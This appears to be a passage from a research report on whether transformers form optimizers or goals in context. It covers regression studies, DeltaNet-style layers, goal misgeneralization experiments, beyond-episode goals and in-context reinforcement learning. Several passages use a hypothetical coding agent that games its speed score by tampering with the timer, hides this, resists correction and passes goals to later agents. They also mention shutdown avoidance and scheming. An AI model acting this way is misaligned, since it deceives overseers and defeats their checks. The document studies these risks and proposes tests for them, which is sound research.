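Variety in the training data mattered here, as it did in the regression studies. Von Oswald and colleagues trained other models on sequences that all shared one $W^*$ and differed only in their starting point. These models predicted well from very early in the sequence, and even a single-layer model did far better than one step of gradient descent. Their weights had less structure, and probes found little sign of the transformed query. The models had apparently stored the rule in their weights, so they did not need to infer it from the context.

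The researchers also gave the models trained on varied sequences a task they had never seen, ordinary regression. The data came as a list, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, in which each $y$ depends on its $x$ but the next $x$ is random. The models' errors eventually fell as the list grew, so they were learning the new task from context. But their first layers still bound every pair of neighbors, including useless ones such as $(y_1, x_2)$. This made the error rise briefly before it fell, as it sometimes does in language models, and kept it higher than necessary. Ordinary least squares showed the same pattern when fitted to the same mixture of useful and useless pairs.

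This is a small case of an inner objective that no longer suits the task. The models kept predicting every token from the one before it because training had given them that loss. The researchers reduced the error considerably by placing a special, optimized separator token between the pairs. So the context can affect how well the model uses its data, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the context replaced the prediction loss with another kind of objective.

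Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked when training provably produces a model that performs gradient descent. They studied a single linear attention layer, with tokens already bound in pairs, and noiseless sequences $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$. Their $W$ is diagonal, with complex entries of absolute value one, so each coordinate changes independently. In this setting, the result of training depends on the distribution of the first token, $x_1$.

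Their condition concerns products of powers of up to four different coordinates of $x_1$. Any such product must average zero if at least one coordinate appears in it only to the first power, and certain higher averages must be finite. Independent coordinates with an average of zero meet the condition if their moments are finite, as normally distributed ones do. Under this condition, and with starting weights that treat all coordinates alike, Zheng and colleagues proved that training converges to a layer that takes one gradient step on $L_t$, starting from $\Phi = 0$. For long training sequences, the step size approaches

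$$\frac{1}{t-1} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^6]}$$

where $x_{1j}$ is any coordinate of the first token.

This layer is often a poor optimizer. If the coordinates are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the ratio of averages is $3\sigma^4 / 15\sigma^6 = 1/(5\sigma^2)$, and the predictions average only a fifth of the correct values, regardless of context length. The step is small because squared error gives the most weight to rare large coordinates, where a larger step would overshoot. One step does give the right answer for some special distributions, such as first tokens with a single nonzero entry of fixed size. Zheng and colleagues expect deeper models to do better, as they did in experiments by von Oswald's group.

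The proof that training does not generally lead to plain gradient descent assumes that the first token is always a vector of ones, which violates the condition. Training then pushes weights that link different coordinates away from zero, and the final layer no longer takes a plain gradient step on $L_t$. In simulations with five coordinates, the layer seemed to take something like a preconditioned step, with the adjustment for curvature described earlier. So the negative result rules out plain gradient descent, not optimization in general. Both proofs cover only one layer without softmax, which is much simpler than a language model.

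### The mesa-layer and DeltaNet

If transformers spend many layers on solving a least-squares problem, a designer could build a layer that solves it in one go. Von Oswald and colleagues did this with their mesa-layer. It treats keys as inputs and values as targets, and at each position it computes

$$\hat{\Phi}_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert \Phi \rVert^2$$

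The output is $\hat{\Phi}_t q_t$, the fitted model's prediction for the query. The layer updates its previous solution as each token arrives.

A softmax layer followed by a mesa-layer predicted the synthetic sequences better than a seven-layer softmax transformer. Deeper transformers came closer to this hybrid's performance, and von Oswald and colleagues took this as further evidence for their account. But least squares, the method the mesa-layer uses, is close to the best possible for these tasks, so any transformer that solved them well would come closer to the hybrid's performance. They also trained small language models on text. Hybrids with mesa-layers matched two-layer ordinary transformers and came close to four-layer ones. The researchers say that this does not establish that ordinary language models contain mesa-optimizers.

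DeltaNet, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber introduced in 2021, is a cheaper relative of the mesa-layer. It keeps a matrix $S$ as its memory and takes one gradient step per token, on the squared error for that token alone:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the memory already predicts for that key. This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Linear attention simply adds $\beta_t v_t k_t^T$ without checking what is already there. Suppose the key 1 and the value 2 come up repeatedly and $\beta$ is 0.5. The memory should settle on 2:

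| Memory after | 1 time | 2 times | 3 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| DeltaNet | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Mesa-layer, negligible penalty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The original mesa-layer had to process tokens one after another during training, which made it too slow for large models. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) solved this with a version that processes many positions in parallel and can also gradually forget old tokens. It computes $\hat{\Phi}_t q_t$ with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly improves an approximate solution. The researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text. At a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text about as well as a transformer on average and better than DeltaNet. It did better than the transformer early in a text and worse later. On tests of recalling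 facts from the context, it scored 41.8%, compared with 52.3% for the transformer.

MesaNet also needs more optimization steps for some inputs than for others. A version that stopped once its solution was accurate enough took about nine steps on average and performed as well as one that always took 30.

### Delta-rule layers in released models

Some released language models now run the delta rule in most of their layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next mixes full attention with Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can discard stored information (vLLM, 2025). Gated DeltaNet makes up 75% of the layers, according to heise online's *Alibaba's LLM Qwen3 at the next level*. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba has kept this hybrid design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8.

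The developers give the equations in the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). In the notation used above, each Gated DeltaNet layer computes

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}$$

where $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory survives. Three such layers alternate with one attention layer, because a memory of fixed size can't reproduce every earlier token exactly. In a comparison of 25-billion-parameter models, the hybrid averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks and a model with only full attention 49.9%.

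Kimi Linear, which the Kimi Team released in 2025, uses a close variant in which layers follow the same rule but forget different parts of the memory at different rates (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Newer proposals, including *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) and *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026), change how a layer erases old content.

The designers of these layers wrote gradient descent into the equations, so probes aren't needed to show that the layers perform it during a forward pass. It also means the layers are not mesa-optimizers of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described, because training has to discover those. Von Oswald and colleagues make a similar point about MesaNet, where training finds the objectives but not the optimizers. Training sets the matrices that produce keys and values, which determine what each layer learns to predict and from which inputs.

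The designers chose the loss that such fitting minimizes, whether or not the fitting could ever count as a goal. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the context supplies the keys and values and affects the step size $\beta_t$ and the rate of forgetting, but the inner loss is always squared error, as in the regression construction.

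## When an inner loss amounts to a goal

A transformer that fits a line to the examples in its context is reducing an error. It is a long way from there to an agent that pursues something nobody asked for, and an argument that covers the distance needs four premises:

1. The model runs an optimization process on the material in its context.
2. The context settles what that process optimizes.
3. The objective concerns outcomes in the world and guides what the model does.
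4. The objective departs from what people intended, and the model keeps pursuing it through the episode.

The regression studies support the first premise for small models, though some researchers dispute even that. They don't support the second, since the loss is squared error whatever the prompt contains. The third and fourth premises hardly apply, because a model that only outputs a number has no actions to guide.

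### The dispute over the regression result

Soon after von Oswald and colleagues released their paper, readers began arguing online about what it showed. Some took it as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer in a way that includes ordinary training by gradient descent, so a network that takes gradient steps on a loss seems to count too. The result also weakened an older argument that an internal optimization algorithm would be too inefficient or unnatural for training to find.

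Critics replied that the network contains no general method of optimization. The trained layer computes one particular function, which happens to be the derivative of another, and can't differentiate any other function it is given. Suppose the context holds three examples with the input 1 and the targets 1, 1 and 10. The slope with the lowest squared error is 4, the average of the targets. The slope with the lowest total absolute error is 1, the median, because absolute error gives an outlier less influence. Repeated steps by the layer move the slope toward 4, and nothing in the context can make them move it toward 1 instead. A gradient step on absolute error uses only the sign of each error, which linear attention can't compute, so an engineer would have to build a different layer.

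In ordinary training software, a programmer can replace the line that defines the loss and leave the rest alone, which makes the process retargetable. One participant in the discussion *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* defines search by this property, as a process that takes in an objective and returns something that scores highly on it. The regression layer doesn't meet this definition because it takes in data but no objective.

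The critics had a good reason to insist that an optimizer must be able to change its objective. Without that requirement, anything would count as an optimizer, even a bottle cap. For any system, you can make up a function that is highest when the system does exactly what it does, and then say that the system maximizes it.

But the conclusion that the layer optimizes nothing seems too strong. Unlike a bottle cap, the layer lowers a measurable error on data it has never seen, and it kept doing so when the researchers applied it many more times than in training. The objection weakens the second premise more than the first, because the layer may well be optimizing, but the context does not determine what it optimizes.

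### How much of a circuit may change

Retargetability is also hard to define precisely. Suppose a circuit could take gradient steps on any of three losses, depending on the prompt. Given the three examples above, it would return 1 if the prompt called for minimizing absolute error, 4 for squared error, and 5.5 for the largest error. Would that be one retargetable optimizer, or three fixed ones and a switch? What if no prompt could work the switch, and an engineer had to change a number inside the network? If the engineer had to change half the circuit, it would be odd to say that the same optimizer had a new objective. One defender of the regression result raised these questions and suggested that there may be no clear cutoff, as with many other terms in AI alignment, including "agent".

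A vague boundary does little harm here, because the second premise concerns only switches that the context can operate. A switch that an engineer can operate matters because some alignment researchers hope to find a retargetable search process inside a model and point it at a better objective. That would require only that someone with access to the network could redirect the search.

*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can choose between learning algorithms according to its context, so a prompt-operated switch is possible, at least in a limited form. The transformer splits the examples into two groups, runs several algorithms on the first and checks their predictions on the second. One version chooses the penalty for ridge regression. Suppose the first group holds the pair (1, 3) and the second holds (1, 2). Without a penalty, the fitted slope is 3. With a penalty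 of 0.5, it is $3/(1 + 0.5) = 2$, which predicts the second pair exactly, so the transformer uses the penalty. If the second pair were (1, 3), the transformer would use no penalty.

The penalty is a term in what ridge regression minimizes, so the context determines part of the inner objective by selecting it. But the weights contain both the candidate penalties and the rule for choosing among them, which is to pick the one with the lowest squared error on the second group.

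By contrast, a language agent asked for the cheapest flight and then for the fastest will use the same skills for both. Its objective is a piece of text in the context, so the agent as a whole is retargetable even if no single circuit inside it is. Given the objection, we can't infer goals from regression circuits, but a context can still set an agent's objective, since instructions do that all the time. It is an open question whether anything else in the context can do so, such as a score that keeps appearing or the agent's own earlier actions.

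### Fit to data and effects on the world

The other objection is about the kind of objective a regression loss is. The loss depends on pairs already fixed in the context, so a model can lower it only by predicting better.

A greenhouse might have two systems. One predicts the temperature from past readings and tries to match the record. The other controls the windows and has to keep tomorrow's temperature at 20 degrees. Only the second can do better by changing conditions in the greenhouse. It would also do worse if someone cut its power, so an objective like this can give a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off. Much of the worry about mesa-optimizers rests on such reasons, and an inner loss that only measures fit to data doesn't give a system any.

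Defenders of the result answered that this objection is beside the point, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not require an objective about the world. If it did, gradient descent on a fixed set of texts would not be an optimizer either. Both sides can be right, since the small transformers may contain optimizers that are harmless. The defenders largely agreed that the result is not direct evidence of power-seeking, and that one can still argue that training favors inner objectives concerned only with prediction.

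The distinction between fit and consequences is harder to draw when a model's predictions are also its actions. An agent built on a language model acts by producing text, some of which a computer executes as commands. Suppose its context reads like the record of someone determined to raise a score by any means. A model that predicts how the record continues would produce commands that raise the score. The forward pass might only be fitting the text, yet the agent's behavior would depend on outcomes in the world. This behavior would last only as long as the context kept making such a character likely, but that could be the whole episode. The third premise should therefore be checked against the agent's behavior, because the absence of a world-directed loss inside the network isn't enough to decide whether the premise holds.

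### Search and control

The first premise, that the model runs an optimization process, may also be stronger than necessary. The alignment researcher Abram Demski made this point in response to Hubinger and colleagues. His essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two things people call optimization. Selection means trying many options, scoring each one and keeping the best, as gradient descent does during training. It doesn't matter how bad the rejected options were. Control means steering a single course of events, where every action affects the outcome and can't be undone. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a heat-seeking missile, which may follow its target using sensors and formulas without comparing possible flight paths. A chess program does both, because it controls the game by searching through possible moves.

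In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search or planning algorithm to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any learned strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, including simple feedback rules and memorized tricks, so mesa-searchers are one type of mesa-controller. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he argues that a mesa-controller as effective as a mesa-searcher would be just as concerning, because the harm comes from a system's effects, not its algorithm.

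He also doubts that anyone can say where search ends. He describes a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables. Between them, in order, are heuristic search, methods like Newton's that improve an answer step by step, calculus, which can find the answer directly, and decision trees. The regression studies provide examples from the middle of this list, such as the Newton-like method and the exact formula. When both give the same predictions, which one the model uses makes no difference to a user.

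The coding agent from the beginning sees a speed score after every attempt. A mesa-searcher would imagine several changes to the program, estimate the score for each and choose the change with the highest estimate. A mesa-controller might follow a much simpler rule and do more of whatever was followed by a higher score. With enough attempts, the simple rule could also lead the agent to tamper with the timer.

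Dropping search from the definition creates two serious difficulties. One is that the term then covers too much. The researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that any highly competent policy would count as a mesa-controller. Demski accepted this and proposed excluding totally myopic systems, such as one that answers each question well without considering what happens afterwards. He admitted he wasn't sure how to define "totally myopic".

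Demski himself raises the other difficulty, which is how misbehavior generalizes. If a model has only learned a collection of tricks, one bad trick gives us little reason to expect another that pushes in the same direction. A model that represents an objective explicitly, and works out its actions from that objective and its knowledge of the world, could find new ways to pursue it. Demski considers this perhaps the most natural sense in which a system "has" a misaligned goal, though he still wants to guard against controllers in general. In the coding example, a model following the simple rule might happen upon tampering with the timer, but if the user locked the timer away, it would probably have no alternative, while the planner would look for another way to pursue its objective.

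*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a middle position. It compares a neural network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move, too little time to search through lines of play, and so relies on heuristics built up over years of searching. A forward pass also has a limited number of steps, and the essay predicts that networks will mostly use messy stacks of heuristics that contain pieces of search. On this view, mesa-optimization increases gradually with a model's abilities, and it is more useful to ask whether a system can make long-term plans than whether it "truly" mesa-optimizes. Such planning is easier for a model that writes out its reasoning or stores notes.

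That seems the better question to ask about agents, which do much of their planning in text they later read. For goals formed in context, the first premise can be weakened to the claim that the model steers effectively toward something, by whatever means. The argument then depends more on the other three premises.

### An agent that follows the wrong guide

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe two cases in which a model learned something during use and then acted on it in an unwanted way. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal, even though the feedback in training was correct.

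The first case is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and colored spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order that changes at random each episode. The agent gets a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative one for reaching a wrong one, and it can observe its past rewards. In training, the world often included a partner that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone. Reinforcement learning never directly rewarded following, although a separate part of the training taught the agent to predict the partner's location.

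Shah and colleagues then tested the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always goes to a wrong sphere next and stays for the whole episode. Over 100 runs in worlds with five spheres, the agent kept following the anti-expert and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, although it could observe the negative rewards. The intended behavior was to notice the first penalty, stop following and explore.

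With the anti-expert, the agent was clearly still competent, since it navigated around obstacles to one wrong sphere after another. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is an ordinary breakdown. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) report that they did not design the anti-expert failure but came across it through earlier work on how agents learn from others.

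If the agent has a goal, only part of it comes from the context. The route does, since with the same weights the agent takes the right route behind an expert and a wrong one behind an anti-expert. But the policy of following the partner comes from the weights, and training had given the agent no reason to distrust a partner. This fits a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues described, in which a model's objective points to something that the model fills in from its input. The second premise is therefore half true. The third holds within the simulated world, and so does most of the fourth, since the agent persists despite penalties.

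However, the agent could see the anti-expert at every step, so a simple habit of staying close to its partner is enough to explain its persistence. One could test this by letting the anti-expert lead the way once and then removing it, since in training the agent could remember a route after its partner had gone. If the agent kept to the wrong order alone, despite the penalties, then what it had picked up from the context would be persisting without a partner to follow.

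### A model that asks needless questions

The second case more closely resembles language agents. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, a prompt with ten worked dialogues. In each, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$. The computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. The prompt opens with a description of a computer that asks for any unknown values and gives the result once it has them all.

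The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each. Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there was at least one unknown. When there were none, it still asked one question. Given $6 + 2$, it asked what 6 was and, when told it was 6, answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

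Other descriptions also fit the ten examples, such as "ask exactly two questions" and "treat every number as an unknown." Gopher did not ask two questions about $6 + 2$, which rules out the first, and it asked only about $g$ in $-1 + g$, which rules out the second. "Ask at least once" fits both results, but it summarizes Gopher's behavior, and nobody found it inside the network.

The context influenced the behavior much more here than in the sphere case. Gopher received no training between the ten dialogues and the test, and those dialogues share the habit of asking first. Gopher even followed that habit over the written description in the same prompt. Its tendency to continue a pattern came from its weights, as did its arithmetic and English. A comparison with prompts that include an expression without unknowns would help measure how much the examples contributed.

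But it is hard to call this a goal. Gopher asks one pointless question and then gives the right answer. Every dialogue in the prompt has a question right after the expression, so a model that only continued the format would do the same. Nothing suggests that Gopher aims to ask the question, or that it would find another way to ask if the user told it not to.

Shah and colleagues can call it a goal because they define goals loosely. They say a model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as performing some task well without further tuning. The model doesn't need an internal representation of the goal or a desire to pursue it, and the same behavior can be consistent with several goals. This definition suits their purpose of identifying behavior that is competent but misdirected. In this report, a context-formed goal must also persist when circumstances change, and a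 single redundant question isn't evidence of that.

### What came from the weights

A third experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that an agent trained on short episodes can go wrong when it runs for longer. Their agent lived in a grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It got +1 for an apple and −1 for running into a monster without a shield. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. When they let it run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps did not have this problem.

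Anyone watching a single long episode might think that the agent had acquired a taste for shields along the way. In fact, its preference was in the weights from the start and had merely stopped being useful. The same could happen with a language agent that behaves well for an hour and then does something strange: a long episode can bring an agent to a situation where an old disposition shows for the first time. The cases compare as follows:

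| | From the weights | From the context |
|---|---|---|
| Regression layer | Squared error and a way to reduce it | The data to fit |
| Sphere agent | Following a partner and remembering its route | The order of the spheres |
| Gopher | Arithmetic, language and a tendency to continue patterns | The habit of asking before answering |
| Shield collector | A preference for shields over apples | A situation without monsters |

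None of these cases satisfies all four premises. The sphere agent comes closest on action and persistence, and Gopher comes closest on having the context supply the content. A convincing example would need to combine these strengths.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

A goal that an agent forms during one run can concern only that run or extend to what happens later. If the coding agent only wants a high score before its session ends, it has a few hours to do damage, but if it wants the score to stay high in future sessions, it has a reason to leave instructions for later agents or permanently alter the testing tool.

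The vocabulary for this comes from work on scheming, in which AI systems behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural unit, such as a chess game or a conversation, that a developer rewards at its end. The incentivized episode is the period within which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences. A beyond-episode goal extends past the incentivized episode. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible in that time, or as many as possible ever. The reward might be the same for both goals.

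Developers can easily misjudge how far ahead training pushes a model to look if they go only by where they put the boundaries between episodes. Carlsmith discusses a game in which an agent can take a reward of 1 each day or pass a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, one might expect the agent to take the 1. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), simple policy-gradient methods did learn to take the 1, but Q-learning sometimes learned to pass on the 10 about 90% of the time.

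This report uses "episode" to mean one continuous run of an agent in use, which is closer to the intuitive meaning. A goal that extends beyond one run is not necessarily a beyond-episode goal in Carlsmith's sense, because training could have rewarded the model for results across several runs.

Carlsmith suggests that a goal could extend past the end of an episode because goals may have no time limit unless something adds one. A model that has learned the goal of getting a math problem solved may still have that goal after its five minutes are up. Models may also represent time in steps or tokens rather than minutes, which makes their goals less likely to stop exactly where an episode does. However, training tends to penalize a model that gives up immediate reward for later gains. For example, a model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve the problem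 would get a low score.

That counterargument is weaker for a goal that forms during use. Nobody is updating the weights then, so no penalty would remove the goal, although earlier training could still have made the model unlikely to form it. The goal also disappears when its context ends, unless something carries it into another context. Redwood Research argues that ambitious long-term goals would tend to spread because an agent that has one gains from passing it on, for instance through files that other agents read.

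*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* considers a narrower case, an AI that wants reward for its own sake. The lead author's subjective estimates are 55% that such an AI cares only about the current episode, 25% that it also cares about later episodes and protects that motivation from training, and 20% that it cares about later episodes but doesn't protect the motivation. The essay also argues that a model could shift from caring only about the current episode to caring about later ones within a single episode, since a small shift would hardly change its behavior and so would carry no penalty. For the same reason, an observer would find the shift very hard to notice.

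### How to recognize a context-formed goal

Researchers can't yet identify a goal from a large model's weights, so they have to look for it in the model's behavior. The experiments that could reveal a goal follow from the premises, and the coding agent with its speed score can illustrate each experiment.

The simplest test is whether the behavior persists after an experimenter removes whatever prompted it. If the testing tool stops printing scores, an agent with a goal might look for another way to measure the score or write one, whereas an agent that was only reacting to the number would return to its task. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* describes a related test, which puts a model into a context that already contains misaligned reasoning or actions and records whether the model continues, corrects or ignores them. Continuing is ambiguous, as the essay notes, because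 the model may only be playing the role the context assigns it. Departing from the original task is not enough to show a new goal either, because what Menon and colleagues call goal drift need not involve one.

Transfer to new situations is a better guide to whether a goal drives the behavior. Suppose the agent has raised its score by making the timer stop early, and the user then protects the timer. If the agent starts to recognize the test inputs and return stored answers, it has found a different way to raise its score, which copying its own earlier actions would not produce. Several new methods that all raise the score would be stronger evidence, because, as Demski points out, there is no reason to expect separate bad habits to favor the same result.

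To test for resistance to correction, the user could tell the coding agent that only the program's real speed matters, not the score. An agent that had misunderstood its task should then change course. If it agreed but kept raising the score, or hid what it was doing, its behavior would be much harder to explain as a mistake. The sphere agent's indifference to negative rewards may only look like resistance, because the agent may never have learned to treat a penalty as a reason to leave its partner. Experimenters should therefore first check that the agent understands the correction and follows similar ones elsewhere.

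Retargeting tests separate the context's contribution from that of the weights by varying the rest of the context while keeping the weights and the instruction the same. In some runs the tool prints a speed score, in others a memory score, and in others no score. If the agent pursues speed in the first group, memory in the second and neither in the third, the context has supplied what it pursues. If it games whichever score it sees, the weights probably hold a general tendency to raise scores, and the context has determined which one, much as the partner determined the sphere agent's route. Comparing scores with other incidental material, such as a colleague's stated preference or the agent's own earlier choices, would show how general that tendency is.

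A goal formed in context would depend on the early context and then persist despite later correction. Retargeting requires that the objective change easily with the context, which is compatible with resistance to correction because the two are tested at different times. To test retargeting, the experimenter varies the early context across separate runs, before any goal has formed. To test resistance, the experimenter gives a correction late in a single run. An agent is merely suggestible if its objective changes with every new message, and if it has the same unwanted objective in every run, it acquired that objective in training.

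## Agents trained to learn by reinforcement within an episode

A regression transformer only has to match data already in its context. An agent that learns from rewards also has to act, and its actions affect both the rewards it receives and the information it gains. Researchers have trained small agents to learn this way within an episode (which, as before, may include several attempts at the same task) while their weights stay fixed. They call this in-context reinforcement learning. The agents clearly pursue some goal, but it is harder to tell whether training or the episode determines that goal.

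### Exploring first and exploiting later

The simplest test is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. Each pull may earn a reward, and it also gives information about that arm. A player who always picks the arm that looks best so far may settle on a poor one, but trying every arm over and over wastes pulls.

Duan and colleagues, who built the maze agent described earlier, also trained recurrent networks on bandits whose payout probabilities they drew at random between 0 and 1. They compared these networks with methods that people had designed. One was the Gittins index, which gives the best possible choices when the game never ends and later rewards count for less (they used approximations to it). Another was Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The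 average total rewards on 1,000 new bandits were:

| | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network performed worse than the Gittins index on the largest problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, it matched the index. So the network could represent a better strategy than the one it had learned by reinforcement.

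As in the mazes, the need to explore is implicit in these networks' training objective rather than programmed in. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes this point. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network whose training fully succeeded would mimic the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward for an agent that knows how often each kind of task comes up but not which one it has been given.

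The maze results are similar but less consistent. Training gave the agent two attempts at each small maze. On 1,000 new layouts, its successful runs averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, and the second run was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. When given five attempts, the agent did not keep getting faster, possibly because training had never included more than two. The last three attempts averaged between 42.6 and 43.9 steps. The agent also sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. All these figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

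### What the inner learner picks up from training

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed the same approach independently and focused more on patterns that tasks share. One experiment used eleven arms. Nine gave a reward of 1, one target arm gave 5, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, an amount that revealed which arm was the target. The target changed from episode to episode, and each episode had five pulls. On the first pull, the revealing arm gives 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gives 1.4. But an agent that starts with the revealing arm can earn 5 on each of the four remaining pulls. The trained agent used this strategy, but Thompson sampling did not, because the revealing arm never gives the highest reward.

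The inner learner can also adjust how fast it learns. In another experiment, payout probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the agent could only tell the difference from its rewards. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning rule to its choices and found a higher learning rate in the fast-changing episodes. In a visual task, the agent saw two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always earned a reward. In fewer than half of the training runs, the agent learned to pick the rewarded picture every time after a single choice.

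What an agent learns in training can also hurt its performance on other tasks. Agents trained on two arms whose payout probabilities always added up to one did worse on independent arms than agents trained on independent arms. Presumably, they still treated a payout from one arm as evidence that the other was less likely to pay out.

Without the reward in its input, the network performed at chance on every bandit task. So it needs the rewards within an episode to learn which arm is best, but it seeks reward because training selected weights that produced high total reward. If the researchers had trained the same network to minimize total reward, it would presumably have learned to look for the worst arm. No episode was designed to reverse that preference, and there is no sign that any did.

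### Learning, or a policy that responds to observations

In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain has the same two loops, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly through its own activity. Some people interested in AI alignment saw this as evidence that learning algorithms arise spontaneously inside other learning algorithms, and that mesa-optimizers were therefore more likely.

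One critic answered that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning theory and should change nobody's mind. Past payouts are all that distinguishes one arm from another, so any good policy must depend on them. A Pong program's moves depend on the ball's position for the same reason, and nobody calls that learning. On this view, the bandit agent seems special only because researchers traditionally call bandit strategies "learning algorithms". The critic added that good behavior on bandits is almost no evidence about whether the weights contain a search algorithm, since a network could also have memorized good responses.

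One participant replied that training can change the weights only after the agent has acted and received its reward, so the model itself has to find out anything it needs to learn during the episode to act well. Another participant objected that a training algorithm could update the weights after every step, in time for the next action. That is possible in principle, but gradient descent usually changes behavior slowly. Wang and colleagues trained their two-armed bandit agent for 20,000 episodes, whereas the agent with the revealing arm had to change its choice after one pull, and an ordinary weight update would be far too small to produce that change.

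The two sides disagree less than it seems, since the critic accepted that one can reasonably describe the agent either as responding to observations or as running its own learning algorithm. With its weights fixed, the agent gets better during each episode but not at bandits in general, because its memory resets and it starts the next episode from the same place.

The critic seems right that we can learn little from these results about the algorithm inside the network. But an agent can steer effectively without search, as the discussion of search and control showed. These agents do steer effectively toward reward, although they don't get that objective from the episode.

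### Copying a learner

An agent can also acquire this ability without any training that rewards it for success. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran ordinary reinforcement learning on thousands of separate tasks and saved each complete history, from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from what came before it, by minimizing

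$$-\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. Later actions in a history are better than earlier ones, so a transformer can predict the later ones well only if it can infer how the agent would have improved.

In the Dark Room task, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it is on a hidden goal square, and each attempt lasts 20 steps. Given a new goal and an empty context, the trained transformer explored, found the goal and returned to it more efficiently on later attempts. It eventually did as well as a network trained with Duan and colleagues' method. In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There were 6,561 possible combinations of key and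 door positions, and the transformer performed almost optimally after training on fewer than 2,000 of them.

Two comparisons support the idea that the transformer had copied the process of improvement. In the first, a transformer trained only on expert runs mostly failed to improve, because its data contained no examples of learning. In the second, which varied the length of the context, learning began to appear when the context held about one attempt, and near-optimal learning required two to four.

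Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from some learning histories, so that the same progress took a tenth as many attempts. A transformer trained on these shortened histories needed less experience to learn than the algorithm that had produced the originals.

They also tested what happens when training gives the agent a misleading expectation. In their ten-armed bandits, the odd-numbered arms tended to give higher rewards in 95% of training tasks, and at test time the even-numbered arms did. The agent trained by Duan and colleagues' method did well on bandits like those in training but failed to adapt to the reversed ones, even though the rewards in its context contradicted its expectation. The transformer did nearly as well on the reversed bandits as the hand-designed rule it had copied, which has no prior preference for odd or even arms.

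Algorithm Distillation trains an agent to predict actions, yet the resulting agent raises its reward. It acquired this aim from the data, because every history came from an algorithm that was optimizing for reward. Language models also learn from records of people pursuing goals, so a model trained purely on prediction could pick up goal-directed behavior in the same way. But in these experiments the aim came from training, and the agent learned only the goal's location from the episode.

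### Predicting the best action

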